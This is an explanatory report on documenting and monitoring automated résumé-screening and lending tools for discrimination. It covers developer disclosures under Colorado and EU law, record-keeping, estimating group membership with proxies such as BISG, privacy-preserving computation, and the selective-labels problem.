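| Intended use | Supports fair, efficient hiring. | First screening of outside applicants for warehouse and office jobs in the United States. Do not use for promotion, pay or dismissal. |
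| Output | A match score from 0 to 100. | A score from 0 to 100 for fit with the job advertisement. A score of 70 is not a 70% chance of success. Do not compare scores between job types. |
| Test data | A large and diverse set of résumés. | 4,000 résumés that six employers received in 2024–25, from 2,000 men and 2,000 women, by applicants' own statements. 180 applicants were over 60. We had no data on race or disability. |
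| Results by sex | The tool met our fairness standards. | Cut-off 60: 1,000 men and 880 women passed; ratio 0.88 (95% interval 0.82–0.94). Cut-off 70: 400 and 320; 0.80 (0.70–0.91). Cut-off 80: 100 and 73; 0.73 (0.54–0.98). |
| Inputs | Accepts résumés in common formats. | Needs job titles and employment dates. The tool treats missing dates as a break in employment, so send résumés without dates to a recruiter. |
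| Known limitations | Like any AI system, it may make mistakes. | Marks down breaks of more than 12 months. Often misreads two-column layouts and foreign qualifications. |
| Monitoring | Monitor regularly and maintain human oversight. | Each month, count applicants and passes by sex, age group, job type and version. Count résumés without dates by sex. At cut-off 70, contact us if the quarterly ratio falls below 0.70 with at least 1,000 applicants of each sex. |
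| Version and changes | We continuously improve our product. | Version 3.2, 4 May 2026. We give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, the default cut-off or the handling of inputs, with new results by sex. |
| Withheld information | Further details are proprietary. | We withhold the weight of each résumé feature as a trade secret. |

An employer with the vague version can still calculate its ratio of 0.80, but has nothing to compare it with. The employer might have trouble proving that the document breaks the 2026 Act, because it has most of the required headings. Draft Rule 5 would help with some of those headings. "It may make mistakes" hardly gives a deployer accurate expectations of the tool's known limitations, and "proprietary" is not a legal ground for withholding information.

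The detailed version is also less flattering. It shows that the developer knew about the 0.73 ratio at the strictest cut-off and the penalty for employment breaks. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use that, which gives developers a commercial reason to prefer the vague version. For the buyer, those two facts are probably the most useful on the page. The buyer can choose a more lenient cut-off, or check whether long breaks are relevant to the job before rejecting anyone for them.

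Even this document has gaps. If the tool passed 20% of the 180 applicants over 60, the true rate for that group could plausibly be from 14% to 26%. The employer has no baseline for race or disability. The suggested alarm limit is also based on change from the test result rather than on lawfulness, so a ratio of 0.75 would not trigger it even though it is below the four-fifths mark.

### Model cards and datasheets

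Colorado's 2024 Act suggested that developers could deliver information for impact assessments through "model cards, dataset cards, or other impact assessments". A model card is a short standard document on a model's uses, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the format. Its template covers much of what a monitor needs, including results for each group and for combinations of groups, the decision threshold, and the uncertainty of the figures. The paper's sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs gives error rates by age and sex, with confidence intervals.

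A datasheet similarly documents a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) lists questions for a dataset's creators, such as how they collected the data, what information is missing, and whether the data identify subgroups by age or gender. An employer could use the answers to compare the people in the developer's data with its own applicants and judge how far the developer's results are likely to apply to those applicants.

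Neither format has a section for what happens after the sale, such as the customer's checking schedule or alarm limits. A model card also describes only the model, while an employer buys a product that includes a program for reading résumé files, default settings and a cut-off. If that program loses the dates from certain files, the employer can see a gap between groups even when the model's card is accurate. The card also becomes out of date if the developer changes the model without revising the card.

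Published cards also tend to lack detail where a monitor most needs it. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact empty. Most of these models are free downloads, so the study is only indirect evidence about commercial hiring tools, whose documents are often private.

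Large AI companies don't disclose much more about the general-purpose models that many hiring products rely on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave them an average of 40 points out of 100 for disclosure. They disclosed especially little about their training data and how people use their models after release. A standard form would be more useful if developers had to write "not tested" instead of leaving a section blank. The Colorado Department of Law asked about something similar in August.

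### When the product contains another company's model

Suppose the résumé tool sends each application to a large language model. The model's maker supplies the screening company, which supplies the employer. Colorado's draft Rule 4 calls the screening company a "midstream developer". The screening company would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the model maker's documents and then make them available to its own customers. In the Colorado Department of Law's nearly identical example, a company builds an application on other firms' language models and sells it to customers who add their own data.

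The August draft contains a citation error that could defeat the rule. It refers to developer documents under section 6-1-1704 of the Colorado statutes, which covers deployers' notices to consumers, instead of section 6-1-1702, which covers developers' documents. If the draft were read literally, the screening company would have nothing to collect, though a court would probably see what the drafters meant.

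The rule applies where the next company in the chain "further configures" the tool before using it, and lenders have asked what that means. *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), a submission from the American Financial Services Association, argues that merely entering data into another company's product should not count as configuring it. The association worries that its members could become midstream developers by accident. But if the same reading applied to customers, an employer that only uploads job advertisements and résumés might lose its right to the upstream documents.

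The model's maker may not owe anyone documents. Under the 2026 Act, a company that makes a component counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed, configured or otherwise intended the component for such a tool. The Act also excludes a company that doesn't actually know about the integration. In July, before the draft appeared, CCIA, a technology trade association, asked for a narrow reading of these provisions. Its *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026) argues that customers' questions about using a model in hiring, or published examples that happen to include hiring, should not be enough to prove knowledge. On that reading, a company that sells its model to many makers of hiring software might not owe documents to any of them.

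CCIA's point about who can do the testing is reasonable, because the model's maker doesn't know the screening company's instructions to the model, the order in which the company presents candidates or the employer's cut-off, all of which can change the result. The employer could not learn from a general bias score for the language model that the finished tool has a ratio of 0.88. The screening company therefore has to test its own product, whatever documents it receives from upstream.

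The screening company depends on the model's maker to identify the exact version and give advance notice of changes. If the maker gives 60 days' notice before it retires a version, and the screening company needs 25 days to test the replacement, the company can give employers up to 35 days' notice, with new results. If the maker gives no notice, the screening company can't honestly promise the 30 days in the specimen. It can still record the model version with every score and rerun a fixed set of test résumés each week, which would reveal many unannounced changes.

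European law deals with the supply chain more directly. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs. Article 53 separately requires makers of general-purpose models to document those models for companies that build on them. At a minimum, the documentation must include details such as the format of inputs and outputs and the type and origin of the training data. It doesn't have to include results by demographic group, so a screening company that wants those results has to negotiate for them.

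Sometimes a staffing agency operates the tool and an employer relies on the output. The Colorado Department of Law asked who should carry the deployer's duties in that case. AFSA proposes naming one deployer for each decision and letting that deployer reasonably rely on the vendor's documents. This would spare applicants several conflicting notices about one rejection. For monitoring, though, the agency may have the scores while the employer has the final decisions, and neither can calculate the full effect alone. They need to agree in their contract who will combine the two sets of records.

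### Trade secrets, cost and the limits of the statute

Businesses object most strongly to disclosing tests. AFSA argues that a duty to disclose all tests and complete results could expose proprietary validation methods. It asks that developers be free to describe testing "at a summary level", and to describe training data and limitations only in enough detail for responsible use. Many of AFSA's members both buy models and build them for others, so they would receive these documents as well as write them.

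But a summary can be too short to be useful. "We found no statistically significant difference between men and women" would be true of a test in which 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women passed, even though the women's pass rate was only 0.76 times the men's. If the summary included those four counts, the employer could see how weak the test was, and a competitor could learn very little about the model. New York City already requires employers to publish selection rates or scoring rates by sex and race from their audits of hiring tools, so it is hard to argue that such figures are inherently secret.

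The trade-secret argument is stronger for the weight of each résumé feature and for the test résumés. An applicant who knew the weights could write a résumé to suit them, and a developer that shared its test set would have to build another. The draft rules would let a developer withhold a trade secret if it gave the legal ground and still met the Act's requirements in some other form. For example, the specimen names the penalty for employment breaks without giving its size. The deployer could also sign a confidentiality agreement, which isn't practical for a disclosure to thousands of consumers.

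Cost is harder to judge because, as Crenshaw complains, the Colorado attorney general's office has published no quantitative analysis of what compliance would cost businesses. AFSA reports that one member expected to spend more than $200,000 and four to six months complying with rules affecting an estimated 10 to 15 employment decisions a year. The member's cost estimate is for handling adverse decisions, so it doesn't show what developers' documents would cost.

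The cost per customer depends heavily on how many customers the developer has. Suppose a test by group costs $40,000. A developer with 200 customers spends $200 per customer, and one with four spends $10,000. Both pay again whenever an update requires a new test. A small developer has a fair case for simpler requirements. But if no developer runs the test, every customer has to run it separately or go without, and most employers don't have 4,000 résumés with the applicants' sex recorded.

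The objection about legal authority is the most serious one for Colorado. The legislature removed the item on testing, and the attorney general can only implement and clarify what remains. A rule ordering developers to run new tests for discrimination would be hard to defend as a clarification. A rule requiring them to disclose results they already have is easier to defend, because a ratio of 0.73 at a strict cut-off is fairly clearly a "known risk". A rule requiring developers to admit that they did no testing falls between the two. The lack of testing could count as a known limitation of the product, though a developer might reply that the Act covers limitations of the tool and not gaps in the developer's research.

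Consumer groups make the opposite criticism of the draft. EPIC calls it a positive step but says deployers can use some of its provisions to evade responsibility. The word "should" in Rule 5 could create a similar problem. An employer that receives no monitoring method from its developer can blame the developer for its own failure to monitor, and the developer can answer that the rule only recommended providing one.

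Even before the rules are final, a deployer can make a document like the specimen a condition of purchase, with a right to new group results before each update. Large employers and public agencies can probably insist on this. A shop with 30 employees usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms, so it depends much more on what the law requires.

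## What data must the deployer keep, including data on protected groups?

The developer's documents give the employer in the résumé example a baseline. To compare live results with that baseline, the employer needs a record of every application, including those the tool rejected. If it deletes the rejected applications, it will know that 200 men and 160 women passed but not that 1,000 of each applied, so it cannot calculate selection rates. It also needs to know each applicant's group, and this is the information it is most likely to lack.

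### What a decision record contains

The entries below describe one invented applicant.

| Field | Example | A question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | 3.2 | Did the ratio fall when the developer released an update? |
| Inputs | The résumé file, and the text the tool extracted from it | Did the tool lose employment dates from more women's résumés than men's? |
| Score | 66 | What would the ratio have been at a cut-off of 60? |
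| Cut-off | 70 | Did fewer women pass because scores changed, or because someone raised the cut-off? |
| Recommendation | Reject | Did the gap arise in the tool or in the recruiters' decisions? |
| Human decision, and reason for any override | Interview; recommended by an employee | Do recruiters rescue men more often, and on what grounds? |
| Date | 14 September 2026 | Did the gap last all year or open in one quarter? |
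| Eventual outcome | Hired; completed probation | Did the women who passed do as well in the job as the men? |

The score is worth keeping even though the tool only passes or rejects people. The employer can use the scores to quickly recalculate the ratio for past applicants at any cut-off it is considering. Otherwise, it would have to run the old résumés through the tool again, which may be impossible if the supplier has retired the language model behind it.

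Recorded reasons for overrides also help the deployer trace the cause of a disparity. In the earlier example, recruiters' reinstatements lowered the ratio from 0.80 to 0.70. If most of those records give an employee's recommendation as the reason, the employer knows to look at its referral scheme. If the records contain only the final decisions, the employer can't tell whether the recruiters or the tool caused the fall.

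Some of these fields may exist only on the supplier's servers, so the employer should secure a right to export them before it signs the contract. It should record group membership in a separate file, linked to the decision record by a number. Recruiters shouldn't be able to open that file, because they might use an applicant's race in their decisions.

### How long the law requires records to last

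The European entries come from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the Act as it now stands.

| Law | Who | What they must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2026 Act | Deployer | Records reasonably necessary to show compliance | 3 years after the decision |
| Colorado's 2026 Act | Developer | Records reasonably necessary to show compliance, including version identifiers and update notices | 3 years after creating the record |
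| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Automatically generated logs under its control | A period appropriate to the system's purpose, at least 6 months |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Provider (developer) | Automatically generated logs under its control | The same |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Provider | Technical and quality-management documents | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |

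Colorado requires deployers to keep records for a long period but lists few items that the records might contain. According to the Colorado General Assembly's text, they "may include" version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of material changes made to reduce risks. The list omits scores, cut-offs and group membership, and because the Act does not require deployers to check for discrimination, an employer can probably show compliance without them. But a rejected applicant can ask which version of the tool the employer used and what types of personal data went into it. The employer must answer as far as the developer has supplied the information, so it needs to record at least the version and the types of data.

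European law requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, including events relevant to monitoring. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A hiring tool's log won't normally include what happens outside the tool, such as a recruiter's reason for an override or a new employee's performance, so an employer that wants this information has to record it itself.

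Keeping logs for only six months is too short to investigate the slow changes that monitoring is meant to catch. If the ratio slides from 0.88 in January to 0.80 in December, an employer that deletes its logs after six months can't examine the January decisions to find the cause. It could keep monthly counts of applicants and passes by group and version, which contain no individual records, but it could use them only to check causes it had anticipated. If it first suspects in December that missing employment dates caused the drop, the January counts won't help. European data protection law limits how long an organisation may store personal data, so the employer needs a documented reason for keeping full records longer.

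### Three ways to find out who belongs to which group

| Method | What the employer sees | Main source of error | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask applicants | Each person's answer | People who don't answer | Limits on asking in American lending and on sensitive data in Europe |
| Estimate from a proxy | A guess or probability for each person | Wrong guesses, especially if they are related to the decision | European law may treat the guess itself as sensitive data |
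| Let a third party hold the answers | Results for whole groups | People who don't answer | Consent must be genuinely free, and the third party independent |

Asking people which protected groups they belong to usually gives the most accurate answer for each person, but it isn't always allowed. American lenders must avoid discriminating by race in all their lending. Mortgage lenders have to collect an applicant's race, while lenders generally may not collect it for car loans or credit cards. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes one exception, which lets lenders invite applicants to give their race voluntarily for compliance checks.

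Even where the question is lawful, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose the employer asks applicants for their sex after telling them the result. If 60% of those who passed and 30% of those the tool rejected reply, the answers cover 120 passed and 240 rejected men, and 96 passed and 252 rejected women. The pass rates among those who reply are 33% for men and 28% for women, far above the real 20% and 16%, but the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.83, close to the true 0.80. The employer can correct the rates by giving each rejected respondent more weight, because it knows how many people passed in total.

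Now suppose that only 20% of rejected women reply. The apparent pass rate for women becomes 96 ÷ 264 = 36%, and the ratio becomes 1.09. The employer would conclude that the tool favours women. The same correction leaves the ratio at about 1.12, because the employer cannot tell from the data that rejected women were less willing to answer than rejected men.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examines this kind of group-dependent gap and points out that an auditor with missing labels may be unable to tell who was harmed or whether a correction worked. The employer can't calculate separate response rates for men and women, but it can calculate them for people who passed and people it rejected, and it should report both rates next to the impact ratio.

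### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The standard American proxy for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on the race of people with each surname and on where each racial group lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula. For a person with surname *s* who lives in area *g*, the probability of belonging to racial group *r* is

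P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = [P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*)] ÷ [the sum of the same product over all groups].

With only two groups and invented figures, the calculation has four steps:

1. Look up the surname. Of people with this name, 40% are Black and 60% are White.
2. Look up the area. It is home to 3 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 White Americans.
3. Multiply. This gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White.
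4. Divide each product by their total, 1.8. The applicant has a 67% probability of being Black and a 33% probability of being White.

Based on the surname alone, the applicant was more likely to be White, but adding the address reverses that. Versions used in practice have more categories, and an extension called BIFSG also uses the first name.

The multiplication is valid only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin and colleagues note that relatives with the same surname often live near one another. Broad racial categories can also violate this condition. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that "Asian" covers people of Chinese, Indian and Filipino descent, among others, whose surnames and places of residence differ. They still find that BISG's probabilities are generally accurate.

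*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files omit many of their rarer names. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which describes a method for LinkedIn, reports that BISG performs worse for younger people, possibly because it relies on the 2010 census. This matters for an employer that recruits mainly graduates. An employer's applicants also aren't a random sample of the national population, so McCartan and colleagues recommend using the racial make-up of the actual pool instead, where the analyst knows it.

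An analyst can use the probabilities in two ways. Thresholding assigns a person to a group only if their probability of belonging to it meets a threshold, so an applicant with a 67% probability of being Black counts as Black at a 50% threshold but is excluded from the analysis at an 80% threshold. Weighting counts the same applicant as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a White one. Both methods can misestimate the gap between groups even when the probabilities are correct.

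### How proxy errors hide a gap

Go back to the 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and suppose the employer guesses their sex from first names. It is right 80% of the time for each sex, and its errors are unrelated to whether the person passed. Of the people it labels as men, 80% are men and 20% are women, and the reverse is true of those it labels as women. The measured pass rates are then

labelled men: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 16% = 19.2%

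labelled women: 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 20% = 16.8%.

The ratio appears to be 0.875 (16.8 ÷ 19.2), when it is really 0.80. Since the developer's test result was 0.88, the employer would conclude that nothing had changed.

For two groups of equal size and a proxy that classifies a share *a* of people correctly, the measured gap is (2*a* − 1) times the true gap. Here, with *a* = 0.8 and a true gap of 4 percentage points, the measured gap is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points. An employer can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 0.6, but only if it knows the proxy's accuracy for its own applicants and the proxy's errors are unrelated to the decision.

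Even a proxy with high accuracy can understate a disparity when one group is small. Suppose there are 900 White and 100 Black applicants, and the proxy identifies race correctly for 90% of each group. It labels 90 Black and 90 White applicants as Black, so half of the people with that label are White. If the tool passes 20% of White applicants and 12% of Black applicants, the measured rates are 19.9% for those labelled White and 16% for those labelled Black. The measured ratio is therefore 0.80, while the true ratio is 0.60. Xin and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for the regression models that regulators and insurers use. Each group's estimated effect becomes a mixture of several groups' true effects, which pulls the estimates towards the majority's.

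Weighting doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that in one neighbourhood, 90 of the 100 applicants with surname A and 10 of the 100 with surname B are Black, and the rest are White. The tool again passes 12% of Black and 20% of White applicants, whatever their surname, so 12.8% of applicants with surname A pass and 19.2% of those with surname B. Weighting these results by the probability that an applicant with each surname is Black or White gives estimated pass rates of 13.4% for Black applicants and 18.6% for White ones. The estimated ratio is 0.72 instead of the true 0.60, although every probability was correct.

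The surnames contain enough information to recover the right answer. Call the true pass rates *b* and *w*:

0.9*b* + 0.1*w* = 12.8%

0.1*b* + 0.9*w* = 19.2%

The solution is *b* = 12% and *w* = 20%. McCartan and colleagues developed a method, BIRDiE, that applies this idea to many surnames at once. They tested it on voter records from North Carolina, where people state their own race. The true gap in Democratic registration between Black and White voters was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular existing BISG estimate was 24.1 points, and BIRDiE's was 48.5.

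BIRDiE assumes that people of the same race in the same area have the same chance of passing, whatever their surname. This may not hold in hiring. A tool that marks down Black-sounding surnames violates the assumption, and an employer may well be monitoring to detect that kind of bias. BIRDiE suits a process in which neither the tool nor the recruiters see names.

Weighting, by contrast, gives the right answer if the decision depends only on information that is also in the proxy. A résumé tool reads schools, job titles and dates as well as names, so the employer would need the probability of each race given all of these. The census tables behind BISG don't contain those probabilities.

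### When a proxy exaggerates a gap

A proxy can overstate a gap if the same thing affects both the guess and the decision. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one:

| Neighbourhood | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 | 30 | Approves all |
| Low income | 30 | 70 | Rejects all |

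The lender approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. It approves everyone in the rich area and no one in the poor area. An analyst who guesses group from neighbourhood labels everyone in the rich area as A and everyone in the poor area as B, so the approval rates appear to be 100% and 0%. The gap looks larger than it is because the analyst has mislabelled the approved members of group B and the rejected members of group A.

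Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million real mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their race. With location as the only proxy, thresholding overstated the racial gaps in approval and weighting understated them. This was partly because thresholding counted mainly Black and Hispanic applicants who lived where their own group was concentrated, and they had lower approval rates than those who lived elsewhere. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and tended to increase the overstatement.

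The federal consumer finance regulator used the BISG proxy for race in its 2013 case against Ally Bank, a car lender, which led to a fine that Chen and colleagues put at $98 million. Critics objected that the method overstated disparities. Proxies are now moving into insurance, where New York's guidance and Colorado's draft testing rule both envisage their use. Xin and colleagues compared proxy race with self-reported race in North Carolina, using car insurance premiums by postal area, and found that the proxy could understate or overstate racial gaps in premiums. Its errors varied with an area's racial make-up and economic conditions, and were still related to premiums after the researchers controlled for other factors.

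An employer therefore can't assume that the true disparity is at least as large as the proxy estimate. Before relying on a proxy, it should ask a sample of applicants for their group and compare their answers with the proxy's estimates, separately for applicants the tool passed and those it rejected. If the proxy makes different mistakes in those two sets, the simple correction for accuracy won't work.

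### Reporting a range

Sometimes a deployer can accurately report a gap between groups only as a range. Xin and colleagues cite work by Kallus and others showing that proxy data alone generally can't determine the gap's exact size, only which values are consistent with the data. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) offers a simple way to calculate those values when an organisation's own records lack group membership but a separate source, such as a census, includes it.

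A small example shows how wide the range can be. Suppose the employer has 1,000 applicants from each of two areas. The first has 900 White and 100 Black applicants, and 200 people pass. The second has 100 White and 900 Black applicants, and 160 pass. In the first area, anywhere from 0 to 100 of those who passed could be Black. In the second, all 160 could be, and at least 60 must be, because only 100 White people applied there. Between 60 and 260 of the 1,000 Black applicants therefore passed, and the ratio of the Black to the White pass rate could be anywhere from 0.20 to 2.60.

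That range is useless for a decision, but one extra assumption narrows it. If the two groups' pass rates differ by no more than 5 percentage points within each area, the ratio must lie between about 0.76 and 0.93. The employer still can't tell whether the ratio is above the four-fifths mark, but it does know that reporting "0.84", which assumes no difference within each area, would be falsely precise. A reader who doubts the 5-point assumption can substitute another.

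### Europe's limits on sensitive data

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law, prohibits employers from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are personal data but not special categories, so an employer can compare men's and women's pass rates under the ordinary rules, but it needs an exception to compare those of ethnic groups. Estimating ethnicity from surnames may not avoid this requirement, because inferred ethnicity can also count as special category data.

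Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but it must be freely given. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) explains that employers generally can't rely on it because job applicants may fear that refusing will hurt their chances. European data protection authorities regard consent as unlikely to be free under such an imbalance of power.

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act of 2024 let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only in the data used to train, validate and test a system. A deployer that wanted to check live decisions for ethnic bias had no equivalent permission.

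The Digital Omnibus changed this. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deletes Article 10(5) and creates a broader exception in a new Article 4a. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. Deployers of high-risk systems may now "exceptionally" process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights. They must meet all of these conditions:

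- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The deployer limits re-use and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the deployer documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The deployer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
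- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

The article states that it creates no obligation for deployers to look for bias. An employer that never examines ethnicity therefore doesn't breach it.

It is less certain that the exception covers routine monitoring. He and colleagues, writing before the final text, read the Commission's proposal as still limited to training, validation and test data. The final wording for deployers contains no such limit, and an introductory recital states that deployers' own actions can cause bias, giving the example of biased tools for scoring applications for public permits. But the duty to delete data once the bias has been corrected fits a single investigation better than a monthly check that may run for years. The safest reading is probably that an employer may investigate a specific, documented concern and should justify each further round separately.

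In Article 4a, the permission for providers of high-risk systems still refers to their duty to examine training, validation and test data. As a result, although providers must monitor a system throughout its life, they may have a weaker basis than deployers for using the sensitive data that deployers hold. The ban on access by other parties also prevents a deployer that relies on the exception from sending the provider a spreadsheet of applicants' ethnicities.

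Privacy advocates wanted narrower terms. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies advised in January 2026 that such processing of sensitive data should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary", but *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, still lists sensitive data among the areas where the Omnibus "weakens or complicates safeguards".

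### Calculating the ratio without seeing the data

An independent body, such as a university or an auditor, could ask applicants for their ethnicity and give the employer only group results. Applicants might trust it more than they trust the employer, but someone could steal or misuse the sensitive data it collected. In a protocol designed by He and colleagues, neither the employer nor the independent body holds a readable answer after the first few moments. The protocol uses secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. The Boston Women's Workforce Council already uses such methods to measure pay gaps across employers.

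The team consisted of computer scientists, legal scholars and staff of InfoJobs, a Spanish recruitment platform. The lawyers and the company first drew up separate lists of requirements. The lawyers called for a third party independent of the employer, a voluntary request for data made only after applicants know their result, and use of the data only for fairness monitoring. The company wanted several fairness measures, warnings about small samples, results that non-specialists could understand, and software that ran on its existing systems.

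The protocol works as follows:

1. The platform redirects the applicant to a page that the third party runs, with a pseudonymous number in place of a name.
2. The applicant states their group or declines. The third party turns the answer into a number, with a dummy value for people who decline.
3. The third party adds a random number to the answer and sends the sum to the employer. It keeps the negative of the random number for itself and deletes the original answer.
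4. The employer's and the third party's computers jointly calculate group results from the two sets of numbers.

A simplified case shows why this works. Three applicants have passed, and the code is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man:

| Applicant | Answer | Random number | Employer's share | Third party's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 52 | 53 | −52 |
| Second | 0 | 17 | 17 | −17 |
| Third | 1 | 88 | 89 | −88 |
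| Total | 2 | | 159 | −157 |

The employer can't tell from the number 53 whether the first applicant answered 1 with a random number of 52 or 0 with a random number of 53. But when the two parties add their totals, they get 159 − 157 = 2, the number of women who passed. The full protocol also checks which group each hidden value belongs to and drops the dummy values, without revealing any of the values. The employer receives a share for everybody, so it can't find out who declined.

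The parties can use such sums to calculate selection rates at each stage of hiring, selection rates among qualified applicants, and how much recruiter attention each group receives given its position in a ranked list. They can also calculate these for combinations of characteristics. The researchers checked the arithmetic on simulated pools of 10 to 10,000 candidates with built-in penalties for women and older people. The protected calculation differed from an ordinary one by about one part in a billion on average.

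InfoJobs then ran a demonstration on 1,778,532 real applications from 687,638 candidates, covering 8,429 job offers from January to June 2024. The whole process took about 46 minutes on a cluster of up to 12 machines, which is fast enough for a daily or monthly check. Building it took about five months of a data scientist's time, with help from colleagues. Most of that time went into joining the company's data sources and designing the dashboard.

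The demonstration shows that the calculation is practical at scale, but it didn't test the hardest parts of the design. InfoJobs simulated the third party itself, so one company held both sets of shares. It used only age and gender. Candidates had already volunteered both on the platform, and neither is a special category of data. Nobody has yet shown with this protocol that applicants would give their ethnicity or religion to an outside body, or established who that body should be. The privacy guarantee depends on the employer and the third party following the protocol and not pooling their shares.

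Asking people for this data after the decision makes their consent freer, but it also lets the decision influence who answers, as in the example of the rejected women who were reluctant to answer. He and colleagues leave the size of this effect to future research. They also describe the timing inconsistently, since their legal analysis places the request after the result and their technical description places the redirection after the application. For missing answers, they suggest weighting, estimation or a range, but warn that a range may be too wide to act on.

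Results can also identify people even when the underlying data is encrypted. If only one person passes for a job, and the dashboard shows one disabled applicant with a pass rate of 100%, the employer knows that this person is disabled. The researchers recommend a minimum number of candidates for statistical reasons, and the same rule would reduce this risk. Adding random noise to the results, a technique called differential privacy, would protect people further but make figures for small groups less reliable.

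The company's staff found the results harder to interpret than to calculate. In one example, 39.39% of applicants for a job offer were women, which is below the platform's average of 43.30% but above the 35.09% average for comparable job titles. Whether this looks like a problem depends on the comparison. The team could not settle on legally suitable thresholds for every job, which limited the dashboard's immediate use for automatic alerts.

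## What can be measured when the true outcome is late or never seen?

The employer in the résumé example can calculate selection rates and the impact ratio on the day it decides, as long as it has its decision records and knows each applicant's group. Error rates and calibration take longer because the employer also has to know who could do the job, which it never finds out for most applicants.

| Measure | What the employer needs besides each person's group | When it has this |
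|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, impact ratio | The decision | At once |
| Calibration, "pass" | How people who passed perform in the job | Months later, and only for those it hired |
| Calibration, "reject" | How rejected people would have performed | Never, without extra steps |
| False positive and false negative rates | Both kinds of outcome | Never, without extra steps |

### Selective labels

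Selective labels are outcomes that an organisation sees only for people who received a favourable decision. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* with the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether they would fail to return. Lenders have the same problem on a large scale. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lender, which contain 53,367 loans with a known outcome and 337,277 rejected applications with none.

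A lender has repayment records only for loans it approved, so it mostly sees errors that cost it money and misses errors that mostly harm applicants. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a small-loans company that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. The repayment record showed who was right when the AI would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but there was no record when the AI would have approved a loan that an officer had refused.

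A lender can therefore treat two groups very differently while its own figures look identical. In this invented case, group B's applicants have shorter credit histories, so the lender's model is worse at telling which of them will repay:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 360 | 360 |
| Approved, defaulted | 40 | 40 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 140 | 440 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 460 | 160 |
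| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The lender sees only the first two rows and the total number of refusals. It approves 40% of each group, and 10% of approved borrowers in each group default. But it refuses 140 of the 500 creditworthy applicants in group A (28%) and 440 of the 800 in group B (55%).

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equal results across groups among accepted people don't guarantee equal results overall. One common measure is the share of creditworthy people whom the lender approves. If it is calculated only among approved borrowers, it is 100% in every group whatever the lender does, so it can't show a difference between groups.

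Without further assumptions, the lender can report only a range. Anywhere from none to all of the 600 refused applicants in each group might have repaid, so the lender may have refused between 0% and 62.5% of the creditworthy people in either group. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that some questions can still be answered with data this incomplete. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a model would approve everyone with a certain profile, which 100 people in each group have. Loan officers had approved 80 of the 100 in each group, and 56 of those 80 defaulted. Even if the other 20 would all have repaid, refusing all 100 would be a mistake for 44 people, and approving all 100 would be a mistake for 56. Refusing them is therefore more accurate for both groups and leaves the gap in approval rates unchanged.

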